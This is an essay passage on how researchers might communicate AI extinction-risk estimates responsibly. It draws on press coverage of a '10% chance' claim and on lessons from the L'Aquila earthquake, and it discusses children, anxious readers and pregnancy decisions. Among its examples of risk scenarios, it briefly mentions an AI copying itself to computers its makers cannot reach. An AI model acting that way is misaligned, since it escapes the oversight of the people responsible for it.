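Hubinger's post lost part of its meaning as it spread. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger had said current risks were low and that he was worried about future systems without proper safeguards. Neither that headline nor CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* includes these qualifications. The CBS headline is also ambiguous, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a much milder claim than a 10% chance that it will. Speakers can't control headlines, but they can put the qualification in the same sentence as the number, so that reporters are less likely to omit it.

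A fuller version might read: "I think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that AI will kills everyone within ten years. That is my own judgement, not a calculation, and it could easily be far too high or too low. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical answer was 5%, and some said zero. I am worried about much more capable systems that companies may build without knowing how to control them, not about today's systems." He could then name a bill or safety standard he supports and tell readers how to contact their representative about it.

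This would make a duller post, and fewer people would share it. Some of the advice behind it is also better tested than the rest.

| Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Give a range, not only a single number | Several large experiments on trust, none about extinction |
| Pair the threat with something people can do | Meta-analyses of fear appeals, mostly about health |
| Give the absolute risk as well as any increase | General research on how people understand risk |
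| Say whose estimate it is and who disagrees | Surveys that show how widely experts differ, but no trial with AI warnings |
| Keep scenarios separate from forecasts | Inconsistent answers in surveys when a question names a cause |
| Avoid dates that sound like deadlines | The history of failed predictions |

Understanding Uncertainty's *More lessons from L'Aquila* explains that the absolute risk matters because twice a very small risk is usually still very small, so saying "the danger has doubled" can frighten people for no good reason. But people deserve to know when a small risk has grown, so they can decide for themselves whether to take precautions. An AI researcher who raises his estimate from 5% to 10% should therefore give both figures.

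Naming the person who made an estimate keeps audiences from taking it as the view of scientists in general. Reporting dissent is just as important, but citing only LeCun and Yudkowsky can wrongly suggest that researchers are evenly split between them. Most researchers' views fall somewhere in between, so a median and the range of answers describe them better.

A speaker can meet Hamiel's demand for details by describing scenarios, such as an AI helping someone design a pathogen or copying itself to computers that its makers can't reach. Naming a cause can make a danger seem more likely, so the speaker should say that the scenario is one way extinction could happen and that his percentage covers every way.

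A speaker can keep a date from sounding like a deadline by estimating the risk over several periods, such as the next three, ten and 30 years, and by saying what he would conclude if the first period passed safely.

The advice to offer people something to do has the best evidence in the table, apart from the advice on ranges. That evidence comes from experiments on fear appeals. PreventionWeb reports that after L'Aquila, researchers also recommended telling the public both the risk and how to protect themselves. The action has to reduce the danger. Learning about AI or hugging their children doesn't, and a reader who is told to do these things and notices this may feel more helpless than before.

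Even a carefully worded warning can be misunderstood. *Lessons of the L'Aquila Lawsuit* compares the earthquake with a flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where residents were reassured by a forecast meant to alarm them. Speakers could test a warning beforehand by asking a few dozen people what they think it means. Jordan's commission on earthquake forecasting recommended publishing probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as crises, so that the public learns how to read them. AI researchers instead discussed their probability estimates among themselves for years, and many people first saw one in the most alarming week of 2026.

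### Children, anxious people and pregnancy

The case for warning adults mostly doesn't apply to young children. They can't vote, they aren't deciding whether to save for retirement or have children, and they rely on adults to judge which dangers are serious. A parent has little reason to tell a six-year-old about the risk of extinction from AI. Saying nothing is harder to justify with a 12-year-old who has already seen Coxon's thread, because she may conclude that the subject is too terrible to discuss.

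Parents can start by asking their child what she has heard and what she thinks it means. If she asks whether AI will kill everyone, they can say "some people who know a lot about it are worried, others aren't, and many people are working to prevent it," which is true and doesn't promise too much. "No, of course not" is an assurance like the one in L'Aquila, and she may stop believing her parents if she later reads otherwise. Karnal and Kreiter (2026) worry in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI* that adults are so absorbed in what might go wrong that they overlook what is going right. Parents can tell her what is going right too, as long as they don't use it to avoid her question. This advice is common sense, and nobody appears to have tested it in conversations about AI. A teacher or visiting speaker should be more cautious than a parent, since they won't be there if the child is frightened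 at bedtime.

Roughly one person in 25 has an anxiety disorder, so a post that reaches 50 million people will probably reach about two million people who have one. That is a reason to leave out things that add fear without adding information, such as countdowns, pictures of dying children, or instructions to keep watching for updates, but not a reason to keep the information from everyone else. In a private conversation, the speaker can also ask whether the other person wants to talk about it, and stop when she has heard enough. He shouldn't lower his estimate of the risk to calm her, since the relief probably wouldn't last.

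A woman who is already pregnant when she reads a warning may feel that she has days or weeks to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, while other people can put off deciding about children for years. The post isn't enough to base that decision on. It contains nothing about her health, her partner or how much she wants the child, and even on Hubinger's figure humanity will probably survive the decade. Someone she trusts, or a doctor or counsellor, can help her work out whether the warning has changed what she wants or has frightened her for the moment. The decision remains hers, and they shouldn't mock her fear to influence it.

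### When an irreversible choice may follow

Speakers know that some listeners will act on what they hear, and the more specific the advice, the more responsible the speaker is for the results. Hubinger gave an estimate, and a reader who stays childless because of it has also used her own judgement about what it means for her. Mo Gawdat went further and advised people to wait before having children. Anyone who gives that advice should also say that waiting can leave a woman unable to conceive. They should explain how sure they are and what they would tell a woman of 39.

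A speaker who mentions his own choices, as Soares did when he said he wasn't saving for retirement, should also say how likely he thinks extinction is. Otherwise a listener who gives it a 10% chance may copy a decision that suits someone who thinks it very likely.

A speaker who changes his mind owes the people who relied on him a correction, as prominent as he can make it. Corrections rarely reach as many people as warnings do. He could make his more likely to be seen by promising at the outset to publish his current estimate on the same date every year, whether or not it has changed, so that readers know when to look. If Hubinger comes to think in 2028 that the chance of extinction is 1%, the woman who gave up her plans for children at 32 will be 34, and may still be able to have a child if she hears about the new estimate.
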